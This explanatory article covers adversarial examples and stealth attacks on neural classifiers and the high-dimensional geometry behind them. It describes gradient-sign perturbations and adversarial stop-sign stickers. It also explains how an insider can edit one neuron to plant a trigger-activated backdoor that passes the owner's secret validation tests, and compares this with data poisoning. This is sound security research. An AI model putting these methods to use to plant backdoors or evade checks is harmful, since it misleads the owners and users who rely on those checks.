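# Adversarial examples and stealth attacks on AI systems, and why high dimension makes them hard to rule out

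## What are adversarial examples and stealth attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that lies within a small, stated distance of another input but gets a different answer from a machine-learning model. In the usual illustration, someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, and the model's label changes completely. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, changed a label from "golden retriever" to "cabbage butterfly" this way, using a network trained on over a million images. A stealth attack changes the model rather than the input. Someone with access to the model alters a small part of it so that it gives an answer of the attacker's choosing on one particular input, the trigger, while its outputs on the owner's tests stay the same or nearly the same.

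Adversarial examples and stealth attacks both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of learned models under deliberate attack. They need different kinds of access and call for different defences, but mathematicians have tied both to the high dimension of modern models. These models work with very long lists of numbers, and geometry in thousands of dimensions is unlike geometry in two or three.

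### Classifiers, features and boundaries

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three intensities for each of its 1,024 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Such a picture is a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is called the space's ambient dimension. The classifier is a function *f* from this space to a finite set of labels. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough, positive for one label and negative for the other.

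A neural network computes its scores in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in a layer's output are called features. Together they represent the input at that stage, and the space of all such lists is the layer's feature space. The network can be split after any layer, or before the first, into a map Φ that turns the input *u* into features and a map *F* that turns the features into a score, so the whole network computes *F*(Φ(*u*)). If the split comes before the first layer, the features are the pixels.

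A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes, for example from "cat" to "dog". This surface is flat for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A neural network's boundary is curved and can't be drawn in 3,072 dimensions, but the gradient gives a local indication of where it lies. The gradient lists the rate at which the score rises as each input increases. An attacker who knows the network's parameters (a "white-box" attacker) can compute the gradient directly. Higham points out that a "black-box" attacker, who sees only inputs and outputs, can estimate some of its entries by changing inputs slightly and recording how the outputs change.

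Two measures of distance are common. The Euclidean norm of a change is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 0.03 gives a maximum norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.66, while changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives 1 on both measures.

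### The definition of an adversarial example

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the definition in a form that suits theorems. For a classifier *f* and a point *x*, a δ-adversarial example is a point *y* with

*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*y*) and ‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ δ.

In the paper, the double bars stand for the Euclidean norm and the points lie in a ball of radius one in some feature space, but the same definition works for raw pixels and other norms. Any classifier that uses at least two labels has δ-adversarial examples once δ is large enough, so saying that a model "has adversarial examples" means little without specifying the distance and the norm.

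Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the change *r* of smallest Euclidean norm for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used approximations, which were already hard to tell from the original images by eye. This kind of attack is "targeted" because the wrong label is fixed in advance; an untargeted attack succeeds with any change of label.

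### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows in a few lines of arithmetic how a change can be tiny for every input and still large for the score. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and that a certain picture scores 1.5, comfortably on the positive side. An attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these moves takes 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006 off the score, and 3,072 of them take off 1.84. The score is now −0.34 and the label has flipped. No input moved by more than 0.03, which is about 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. (Some pixels may already sit at 0 or 1 and have no room to move in the required direction; the sum ignores this.)

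With 30 inputs and the same weights, the same attack lowers the score only from 1.5 to 1.482, and the label doesn't change. To flip the label, the attacker would have to move every input by 2.5, which is more than the whole range from black to white. With 3,072 inputs, moving each one by a little over 0.024 is enough.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in general form. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have average size *m* and no input may move by more than ε, the attacker can shift the score by ε*mn*. The shift grows in proportion to *n*, while the maximum norm of the change stays at ε. The Euclidean norm of the change does grow, but only with the square root of *n*, which is still more slowly than the shift.

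The comparison between 30 and 3,072 inputs keeps the weights and the score of 1.5 fixed. If ordinary scores also grew in proportion to *n*, the attacker would gain nothing from the extra inputs. The arithmetic therefore shows only what can happen in high dimension, and experiments are needed to tell whether it explains what happens in trained networks. It does describe one simple real model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel digit images. Changing each pixel by 0.25, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

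A neural network has no single list of weights to move against, so the gradient is used instead. The training loss measures how badly the network does on the correct label. The "fast gradient sign method" in the same paper computes the gradient of this loss and moves each input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the classification of a photograph. That is the size of the smallest step in the image's 8-bit encoding.

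### What a norm can and cannot stand in for

A classifier should change its answer when a picture of a cat is replaced with one of a dog, so a changed answer is only interesting if the change to the picture ought not to matter. Researchers usually use a limit on the norm of the change to stand in for that condition. This has a physical justification for very small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a camera storing 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. The justification is looser for larger changes. A norm is easy to compute and lets different researchers test against the same limit, and two images that are close enough in norm do look alike.

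Images that look alike can also be far apart in norm. A tilted picture of a dog still looks like the same dog, but nearly every pixel value has changed. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. For each image they tried every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts and kept any that produced an error. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Robustness to small pixel changes gave no robustness to rotation. The networks date from 2017, but the gap between norm and appearance is a property of the norms, not of the network.

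Adversarial stickers are visible, but people who see them take them for graffiti or decoration. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) reports that a traffic-sign classifier labelled a Stop sign with abstract-art stickers on it "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle. Within months, a rebuttal, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that such signs did not fool standard detectors of the time, which have to locate a sign in a whole scene rather than just classify a cropped picture of one. Later work put the sticker on the camera instead of the sign. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker then doesn't have to tamper with every object of interest, and the pattern is inconspicuous to someone looking at the camera.

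Real attackers may not care whether their changes are visible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade a system that recognises copyrighted video. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will accept the result. Gilmer and colleagues criticised much of the defence literature for assuming tiny perturbations without naming an attacker who would be limited to them. They preferred a broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. That definition fits security practice better, but it doesn't include a measure of distance, which a geometrical theorem needs.

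A bound on the size of a change is hard to apply to text. A word can't be altered by 1%, and adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a full paraphrase can leave it intact. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why work on language models has dropped the bound. Whether an image classifier has failed depends on its input, since the right answer for a cat differs from the right answer for a dog. A harmful reply from a chatbot is a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers let attackers write any prompt they like. *Position* still treats resistance to norm-bounded changes as a useful necessary condition for robustness in images, but not a sufficient one, and describes even that "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

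A better distance would always put two pictures of the same thing closer together than two pictures of different things. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying the pictures, because anyone who had it could classify any new picture perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

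### Changed answers and wrong answers

The definition above does not depend on the correct label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what researchers compare with the model's answer at the altered point *x*′. "Prediction change" definitions use the model's answer at the original point *x*, as Tyukin, Higham and Gorban do. "Corrupted instance" definitions use the true label of *x*. "Error region" definitions use the true label of *x*′, so *x*′ counts only if the model's answer there is wrong.

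All three definitions coincide if the model is right about *x* and the true label does not change within the permitted distance. Otherwise, a point can have an adversarial example under one definition and none under another. For example, a classifier might sort numbers into those above and those below 0.5 without ever making an error. It gives different answers at 0.49 and 0.51, so under the prediction-change definition the point 0.49 has an adversarial example at distance 0.02. Under the error-region definition the point has none, because both answers are correct.

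A model can also make the opposite mistake, keeping its answer when it should change it. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST image of a "3" into a "5" by altering only 20 pixels, and models trained for robustness still labelled it "3". They then examined a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 in the maximum norm could alter its correct answer. If adversarial examples are defined by a change in the model's prediction, those images have none within 0.4. But a budget of 0.4 lets an attacker fade black ink from 1 to 0.6 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to redraw a digit. The model's label matched that of human judges in 60% of cases when the researchers produced such images automatically, and in 12% when they drew the changes by hand. The guarantee held throughout, but it kept the model's answer the same even where the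 true label had changed within the protected distance.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for general use, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that experimenters usually cannot measure robustness under it, because nobody has labelled the altered points. Experiments on image classifiers therefore tend to keep the perturbation small and assume that the original label still applies. That assumption is safe when a photograph changes by a few brightness levels, but not when the perturbations are large and the images are simple, like those in MNIST. Interpreting a robustness figure in such a case requires looking at the altered images.

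### The definition of a stealth attack

In a stealth attack, the attacker changes the model instead of the input. The model's owner keeps a secret validation set, *V*, which is a finite list of inputs and the outputs that the unmodified model gave on them. From time to time, the owner runs the model on the inputs in *V* and compares the results with the recorded outputs. The attacker can edit the model but has never seen *V*.

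Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, state the problem for the two-part model *F*(Φ(*u*)). The attacker replaces the decision part *F* with an altered version *F*ₐ and leaves the feature map Φ alone. For numbers ε ≥ 0 and Δ > 0, the attacker has carried out a successful ε-Δ stealth attack if there is a trigger *u*′, known to the attacker and unknown to the owner, such that

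|*F*(Φ(*u*)) − *F*ₐ(Φ(*u*))| ≤ ε for every *u* in *V*, and

|*F*(Φ(*u*′)) − *F*ₐ(Φ(*u*′))| ≥ Δ.

The attack changes the model's output by at most ε on everything the owner tests and by at least Δ on the trigger. Suppose a model scores pictures for whether they show a Stop sign, with positive scores meaning yes, and that ε is 0.001 and Δ is 6. A trigger picture that used to score 4 can now score −2, so the model no longer detects the sign. No validation picture's score has moved by more than 0.001, so a label can have changed only if the original score was within 0.001 of zero. An owner who compares labels will almost certainly find no change, and one who compares scores will find no difference greater than 0.001, or none at all if ε is zero.

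The definition does not require the model's original answer on the trigger to have been correct. It places no limit on what happens to inputs outside *V* other than the trigger, so an altered model may also go wrong on those inputs and still meet the definition. Nor does it limit the size of the edit. The edit is called "small" because of the kind of change studied in the paper, which can involve as little as the parameters of one neuron, a single computing unit of the network.

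The 2020 paper by Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, which first used the term in this sense, defined it slightly more narrowly. In that definition, the attacker adds the effect of exactly one neuron, ε must be greater than zero, and the output on the trigger must rise by exactly Δ. The later definition also covers attacks that alter a larger part of the model or leave the validation outputs completely unchanged.

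The attacker has the model, chooses the trigger, and knows an upper bound on the number of inputs in *V*, but can't see its contents. For the attacks that the 2021 paper analyses, the attacker also needs a rough idea of how widely the validation inputs spread out in feature space. The 2020 paper notes that someone who had the validation set and could change a large share of the parameters might retrain the model to reproduce every expected output along with the one false one. Keeping *V* secret seems a sensible precaution against such retraining. The probability that an attacker passes validation without seeing *V* depends on the dimension of the feature space.

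Tyukin and colleagues mention that a corrupt, disgruntled or merely mischievous member of the team that builds the system could do this, as could someone in an IT role where it runs. Outsiders can have the same access when models change hands. Organisations download trained networks from public repositories, use a network trained elsewhere as the starting point for a new task, or pay a cloud company to do the training. In each case, someone outside the organisation has had control of the parameters for a while.

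### How a stealth attack differs from data poisoning

The more familiar way to plant hidden behaviour in a model is to tamper with its training data. In data poisoning, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training set, such as pictures with a small added mark and a false label, and the network learns to associate the mark with the label during ordinary training. Security researchers call the result a backdoor, a term that covers any hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, however it was planted. A successful stealth attack also creates a backdoor.

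To poison a model, an attacker must tamper with the training data before or during training, but may never need access to the model itself. A stealth attacker needs write access to the finished model and doesn't retrain it. An owner who inspects every training example therefore won't find evidence of a stealth attack, because the attacker hasn't changed the data.

Poisoning and stealth attacks also differ in how much disturbance they may cause. Tyukin and colleagues stress that a poisoning attack counts as successful if the model's performance on the validation set stays within the margin the user expects. A fall from 95.0% to 94.8% accuracy would probably pass, because training the same network twice can produce a difference that large. A stealth attack must keep the model's output on each validation input within ε of its earlier output, and ε can be as small as one likes. This test is much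 harder to pass, and an owner who sees a model pass it would naturally feel reassured.

### The word "stealth" elsewhere

Other authors use "stealth" differently. Gilmer and colleagues describe a common assumption that attackers must be "stealthy", meaning that a person would overlook their changes to an input. A well-known paper on fooling face recognition has "real and stealthy attacks" in its subtitle, and there too the attacker alters what the camera sees and leaves the model untouched. Usage also varies for attacks on the model itself. In one earlier scheme, which Tyukin and colleagues list under "other stealth attacks", a service provider hides instructions in the low-order digits of a network's weights, and the provider's own software later reads them. That scheme needs the provider's software, whereas the edited model in an ε-Δ stealth attack misbehaves on any computer running ordinary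 software.

### A short history

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the current generation of neural networks. Spammers and researchers were finding ways around statistical spam filters by 2004, and Biggio and colleagues published attacks on other classifiers in 2013. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues at the end of that year drew wide attention because it attacked neural networks, which had just become the best image classifiers available. For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples close to the original image. Of the examples they built against one digit-recognition network, 20.3% also fooled a smaller network, and many fooled networks trained on different data, so chance features of a single training run could not explain them.

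Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in pockets of the input space that random sampling would seldom hit. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed them to the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs. Later work showed that rotations and stickers could also fool classifiers. Researchers kept proposing new defences and finding new attacks, while more theoretical work asked whether any classifier could avoid the problem.

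In their 2020 paper, part of that literature, Tyukin, Higham and Gorban gave stealth attacks their name and analysed them together with adversarial examples in one framework. They concluded that a high-dimensional feature space is a major contributor to both problems. For adversarial examples, their result also requires that the data not be too tightly clustered in the region concerned. Both proofs depend on where most of a ball's volume lies in high dimensions.

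## How do distances and volumes behave in high dimension?

### Volume near the surface

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In *n* dimensions the factor is 2ⁿ, because volume grows as the *n*-th power of the radius. A ball of radius 0.99 therefore fills 0.99ⁿ of a ball of radius 1, and the rest, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, lies within 0.01 of the surface. This outer shell holds 3% of the volume in three dimensions, 10% in ten, 63% in a hundred and 99.996% in a thousand. A small colour picture can consist of 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions the smaller ball holds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume.

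Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, note that in high dimension, most of the volume of a ball in any norm lies near its surface. This applies to cubes too, since a cube is a ball in the maximum norm.

Distances between random points also become predictable. Suppose someone picks each of a picture's 3,072 numbers independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so that the picture looks like television static. Each number adds 1/12 on average to the squared distance from the mid-grey picture, so the squared distance is about 256 and the distance about 16. The individual contributions vary a lot, but the variations largely cancel in the sum, and about two-thirds of such pictures have a distance between 15.87 and 16.13. Two such pictures are almost always about 22.6 apart.

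### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If each direction is drawn as an arrow of length one, and the first axis is chosen to point along one arrow, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that arrow's *n* coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, which must be 1/*n*. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√*n*. This is 0.58 in three dimensions but 0.018 in 3,072, where the angle is typically within about one degree of a right angle.

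Larger cosines are very rare. According to a bound that Gorban and Tyukin cite, the cosine of two random directions lies between −ε and ε with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−*n*ε²/2).

For *n* = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, fewer than one pair in two million falls outside this range, compared with 90% of pairs in three dimensions.

A space of 3,072 dimensions can contain at most 3,072 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more if the angles can differ from 90 degrees by up to 11.5 degrees (a cosine of up to 0.2). According to a related formula in the same paper, if two trillion directions are drawn at random, the probability that every pair meets this looser condition is above 99%.

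### One flat cut separates a point from very many others

Suppose *x* is a random point in a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, and a flat cut passes through *x* at right angles to the line from the centre to *x*. When *n* is large, *x* almost certainly lies close to the surface, so the cut is nearly 1 from the centre. Another random point *y* is also close to the surface, but in an almost perpendicular direction, so it reaches only about 1/√*n* towards the cut. This means *y* is far from the cut, on the same side as the centre.

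Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, derive an exact bound. The point *y* lies beyond the cut only if *x* lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to *y*. That ball has radius at most ½, so it fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the unit ball, and a uniformly random *x* lands in it with at most that probability.

This extends to many points through the union bound, the rule that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. With *N* other points, the probability that any of them lies beyond the cut is at most *N*/2ⁿ. This is below 1% when *N* is below 0.01 × 2ⁿ, which allows 10 points in ten dimensions, about 11 trillion in fifty and about 1.3 × 10²⁸ in a hundred. Only *x* has to be random, and the other points can be anywhere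 in the ball.

A cut that passes exactly through *x* leaves no margin. To leave one, the cut can cross the line from the centre to *x* at a fraction α of the way along, and the same argument works with (2α)ⁿ in place of 2ⁿ. At α = 0.9, the argument still allows 3.4 × 10²³ points in 100 dimensions.

Separating every point in a set from all the rest is harder than separating a single point, because the union bound then has to add up a probability for every pair. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, calculated that, with probability above 99%, every one of 2.7 million uniformly random points in a 100-dimensional ball can be separated from the rest. Their bounds are conservative. In samples of 20,000 random points from cubes, a point was separable from the others considerably more often than their formula guaranteed.

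The mathematician Richard Bellman used the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1957 for the difficulty of optimising over many variables. Others have since applied it to the bunching of distances, which makes it hard to find the nearest match in a collection. Gorban and Tyukin call the separability of random points a "blessing of dimensionality", a term from the 1990s, because it lets engineers correct a model's errors one at a time. The engineers record the model's internal features on an input it got wrong as a list of numbers, then find a flat cut that separates this list from the lists for correctly handled inputs. They change the model's answer only for inputs whose lists fall on the error's side of the cut. This requires no retraining or other change to the original model.

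In *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020) report a test on a network that detected pedestrians. They picked 25 false alarms at random and reduced the network's 4,096 features to the directions in which they varied most. With more than 87 directions, a single linear unit removed all 25 errors without harming the network's performance on its training set. With 50 or fewer, the separation was imperfect. When one unit had to correct many more errors, the network gradually lost correct detections as well. The geometry matters for stealth attacks because an attacker can use this kind of separation as well as an engineer can.

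### Widening half a sphere covers almost all of it

Any point on a sphere of radius one can serve as its north pole. The height of a random point above or below the equator is the cosine of its angle with the pole, so its typical size is 1/√*n*. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Extending the northern half a short way south of the equator is enough to cover almost the whole sphere.

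The isoperimetric inequality extends this from half-spheres to sets of any shape. In its familiar form it states that, of all solids with a given volume, the ball has the smallest surface. The version for spheres concerns widening a set by a distance ε, which means adding every point within ε of it, measured along the surface. Among all sets that cover half the sphere, the half-sphere gains the least. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, combine this with a bound for the half-sphere. If a set covers at least half the sphere, then after widening by ε it covers at least

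1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2).

For *n* = 3,072 and ε = 0.1 (about 6 degrees), the exponent is −15.4 and the uncovered share is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or one part in seven million. On an ordinary globe, widening the northern hemisphere by the same angle raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%.

Even a set *A* that covers only one millionth of the 3,072-dimensional sphere lies within 0.2 of nearly every point on it. To see why, first widen *A* by 0.1, and suppose the result covered no more than half the sphere. The remainder would then cover at least half, so widening the remainder by 0.1 would take in all but one part in seven million of the sphere. The widened remainder would still miss *A*, because every point of the remainder is more than 0.1 from *A*. *A* would therefore have to fit in the one part in seven million left over, which is impossible because *A* covers one part in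 a million. So the widened *A* must cover more than half the sphere, and widening it by another 0.1 covers almost everything.

Mathematicians call this tendency concentration of measure: nearly all the probability in a high-dimensional distribution lies close to any set that contains a substantial fraction of it. Paul Lévy also stated it in terms of functions. If a quantity changes by at most η per unit of distance on the sphere, the probability that it differs from its median by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−*n*ε²/2η²). A slowly varying quantity is therefore almost constant over most of the sphere.

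A picture made of *n* numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Shafahi and colleagues prove that if a set holds at least half the cube's volume, at most a fraction exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the volume lies farther than a Euclidean distance ε from the set. For ε = 1, that is 0.03%. This bound doesn't depend on *n*, but the cube's longest diagonal is √*n*, so a distance of 1 shrinks relative to the cube as *n* grows. The diagonal is about 55 for a picture with 3,072 numbers and about 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers.

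### "Small" depends on the norm

A change of ε in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of ε√*n*, so a change of 0.03 per coordinate has length 0.84 for a 784-pixel digit and 11.6 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Conversely, a change of length 1, spread evenly, moves each coordinate by 0.036 in the digit and 0.0026 in the photograph. The change in the photograph is less than one step of an ordinary 255-step brightness scale.

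A guarantee in one norm can therefore be useless in another. The cube bound above also holds for the maximum norm, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that it is weak there. A change of 1 in that norm can turn any picture into any other, so only much smaller changes are of interest, and for a change of 0.03 the formula gives no guarantee.

Many theorems are set in a ball of radius one, so that the diagonal doesn't grow with dimension. Dividing all distances by half the cube's diagonal, √*n*/2, fits the cube of pictures into that ball. A shift of 0.03 in every coordinate then has length 0.06 in any dimension, so a fixed small distance in such a theorem corresponds to a fixed small change per pixel.

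### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

All these results except the arithmetic of norms assume that points are spread fairly evenly through the space. Photographs are not, so random static practically never looks like one. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples* gives the example of a handwritten 8. One can shift it, rotate it, enlarge it or change the size of either loop and still have an 8, and there are perhaps 7 to 10 such ways to vary it. The ambient dimension, that of the whole space, is 784, but the 8s near this one form a thin sheet with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions in which the data effectively vary.

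Researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of pictures. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) does this using the distances from each picture to its nearest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows as the *d*-th power of the radius, so when *d* is large most of them lie close to the outer edge, just as most of a ball's volume does. The more the distances bunch together, the higher the estimate. Depending on how many neighbours they used, Pope and colleagues obtained estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 26 to 43 for ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 numbers each. To check the method, they applied it to artificial dog pictures from a generator with only ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled around 10.

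Later estimates are higher. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced a method that uses diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. When the noise is very slight, the model's correction points straight back to the sheet of realistic pictures, and the directions of many such corrections show how many dimensions the sheet lacks. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates from this kind of method of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and reports that the nearest-neighbour figures are severe underestimates. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) still calls direct estimation for natural images difficult, and uses synthetic pictures instead. The estimates disagree by a factor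 of ten, but all are far below the number of pixels.

If ImageNet photographs behaved like evenly spread points in 43 dimensions, the outer 1% shell would hold 35% of them, the typical cosine between two of them would be 0.15, and the sphere bound would give no useful guarantee for a widening of 0.1. But an attacker can alter all 150,528 numbers in a photograph, so the length of a change still depends on the ambient dimension.

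A flat cut can work even if the data aren't perfectly uniform. In the theorem by Gorban and colleagues, the density may exceed the uniform density on the ball by a factor of up to *C*/*r*ⁿ, where *C* is a constant and *r* is between ½ and 1. The permitted number of other points then falls from 0.01 × 2ⁿ to 0.01 × (2*r*)ⁿ/*C*. With *C* = 1, *r* = 0.9 and a hundred dimensions, the density may be nearly 38,000 times the uniform density in places, and a random point is still separable from 3.4 × 10²³ others. This limit on density is a form of the spread-out density condition, which Gorban and colleagues call "smeared absolute continuity", or SmAC.

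Data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface violate the condition, because the surface has zero volume and the density on it has no upper limit. Shifting every point at random within a small ball restores a weaker version of the condition. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) shows that smaller shifts require more dimensions for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

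Gorban and colleagues also tried flat cuts on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 well-known people. A network called FaceNet turned each face into 128 features, which the researchers reduced to 57 and scaled to length one. With the cut at α = 0.8, they could not separate 3,826 photographs from all the others. Evenly spread points on a 57-dimensional sphere would almost certainly have produced no failures, and by this measure the faces behaved more like points in 14 to 27 dimensions. Most of the failures came from pictures of the same person, which FaceNet learns to place close together. When the researchers compared each photograph only with those of other people, the number of failures dropped to 37.

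## When does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Since 2018, several research groups have proved that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier has adversarial examples close to most inputs. Each proof combines a geometric fact with an assumption about how the data are spread out. Some of the theorems apply even to a classifier that never makes an error, while others cover only classifiers that already get some inputs wrong.

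### The shell argument

In their 2020 paper, Tyukin and colleagues represent the model's features as points in an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1 and consider a single label, *A*. They assume three conditions:

1. Somewhere in the feature space there is a ball of radius *r* that contains a set *S*.
2. The model answers *A* everywhere in *S*, and every point on the ball's surface has a point within distance Δ where the model gives a different answer.
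3. An input of class *A* falls in *S* with probability at least ν, and nowhere in the ball is the density of class *A* more than *C* times that of a uniform distribution on the ball.

The limit on density is the spread-out density condition (SmAC). A small *C* means the class has no tight clumps in this region. The condition only has to hold for one class inside one ball, so the rest of the data can have any distribution.

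Suppose someone draws an input at random, and let *P*(*A*) be the probability that it belongs to class *A*. The theorem states that, for any ε between 0 and *r*, the input has an adversarial example within distance ε + Δ with probability at least

*P*(*A*) · max{ν − *C*(1 − ε/*r*)ⁿ, 0}.

The proof uses the fact that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. Take an input of class *A* that lies in *S* and less than ε from the surface of the ball. A step shorter than ε leads to the surface, and a further step of at most Δ leads to a point where the model gives a different answer. Since the model answers *A* at the starting point, the end point is an adversarial example. This argument misses only the points of *S* in the inner ball of radius *r* − ε. The inner ball fills a fraction (1 − ε/*r*)ⁿ of the larger one, so by the density limit it holds at most *C* times that fraction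 of class *A*. Subtracting this from ν and multiplying by *P*(*A*) gives the bound. (The printed proof counts the whole shell, including points outside *S* where the model may not answer *A*. Counting only the points in *S* closes this gap and gives the same bound.)

For example, suppose *n* = 1,000, ε/*r* = 0.01 and ν = 1. Then (1 − ε/*r*)ⁿ is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. With *C* = 1, at least 99.996% of the inputs in class *A* have an adversarial example within 0.01*r* + Δ. With *C* = 1,000, the bound is 95.7%. In three dimensions, the bound is 3% with *C* = 1. With *C* = 1,000, it stays at zero until *n* reaches 688.

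If class *A* instead evenly fills a ball with the same centre and half the radius, the volume is 2ⁿ times smaller and the density 2ⁿ times higher, so *C* must be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The theorem then gives no guarantee, which is correct because every input in the class is at least *r*/2 from the surface of the original ball. Much milder clumping has the same effect. If the class fills a ball only 1% smaller in radius, *C* must be about 23,000, which is just enough to reduce the bound to zero. Applying the theorem to the smaller ball brings *C* back to 1, but the inputs that get different answers may then be farther from the ball's surface by the difference between the two radii, and Δ grows accordingly.

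The condition on Δ assumes much of what we might want the theorem to prove. The theorem gives a small perturbation only if Δ is small, which means that every point on the surface already has a different answer close by. The theorem then only extends this from the surface to most of the interior. Even a flat decision boundary through the centre of the ball needs a large Δ, because the surface point farthest from it is a distance *r* away, so Δ must be *r*. Yet nearly all points in a high-dimensional ball lie within a few multiples of *r*/√*n* of such a boundary. The shell argument can't use this fact because it requires a different answer near every surface point.

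Tyukin and colleagues conclude that a robust model needs either concentrated data or a low-dimensional feature space. A decision boundary far from the data, which corresponds to a large Δ in the theorem, would also give robustness. The distances in the theorem are those of whichever feature space the user chooses. If that space belongs to a late layer of a network, a small step in it may correspond to a large change in the picture, or to no possible picture.

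### Regions of any shape on a sphere or in a cube

Shafahi and colleagues don't need any condition on the position of the decision boundary. In their simplest setting, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. A classifier assigns a label to every point, and one class, *c*, has a label that covers at most half the sphere. With two or more labels there is always such a class, and at most one class can fail to qualify. If the density of class *c* never exceeds *V* times the uniform density, then with probability at least

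1 − *V* · √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2)

a random input from the class is either misclassified already or within ε, measured along the surface, of a point with another label.

The proof starts with the region of the sphere that has labels other than *c*. This region covers at least half the sphere, so widening it by ε makes it cover nearly all of the sphere, whatever its shape. An input of class *c* is safe only if it lies in the small part that remains. Because of the density limit, the probability of this is at most *V* times that part's share of the sphere.

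With *n* = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the remaining share is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the class is 1,000 times as dense in places as a uniform distribution, at least 99.98% of its inputs are misclassified or vulnerable. The guarantee disappears once *V* reaches 7.4 million, which is not an extreme value in so many dimensions. For example, a class spread evenly over a cap that stops 6 degrees short of the equator has a density about 300 million times the uniform one. A classifier with its boundary on the equator would protect every point of that cap against changes of up to about 0.1.

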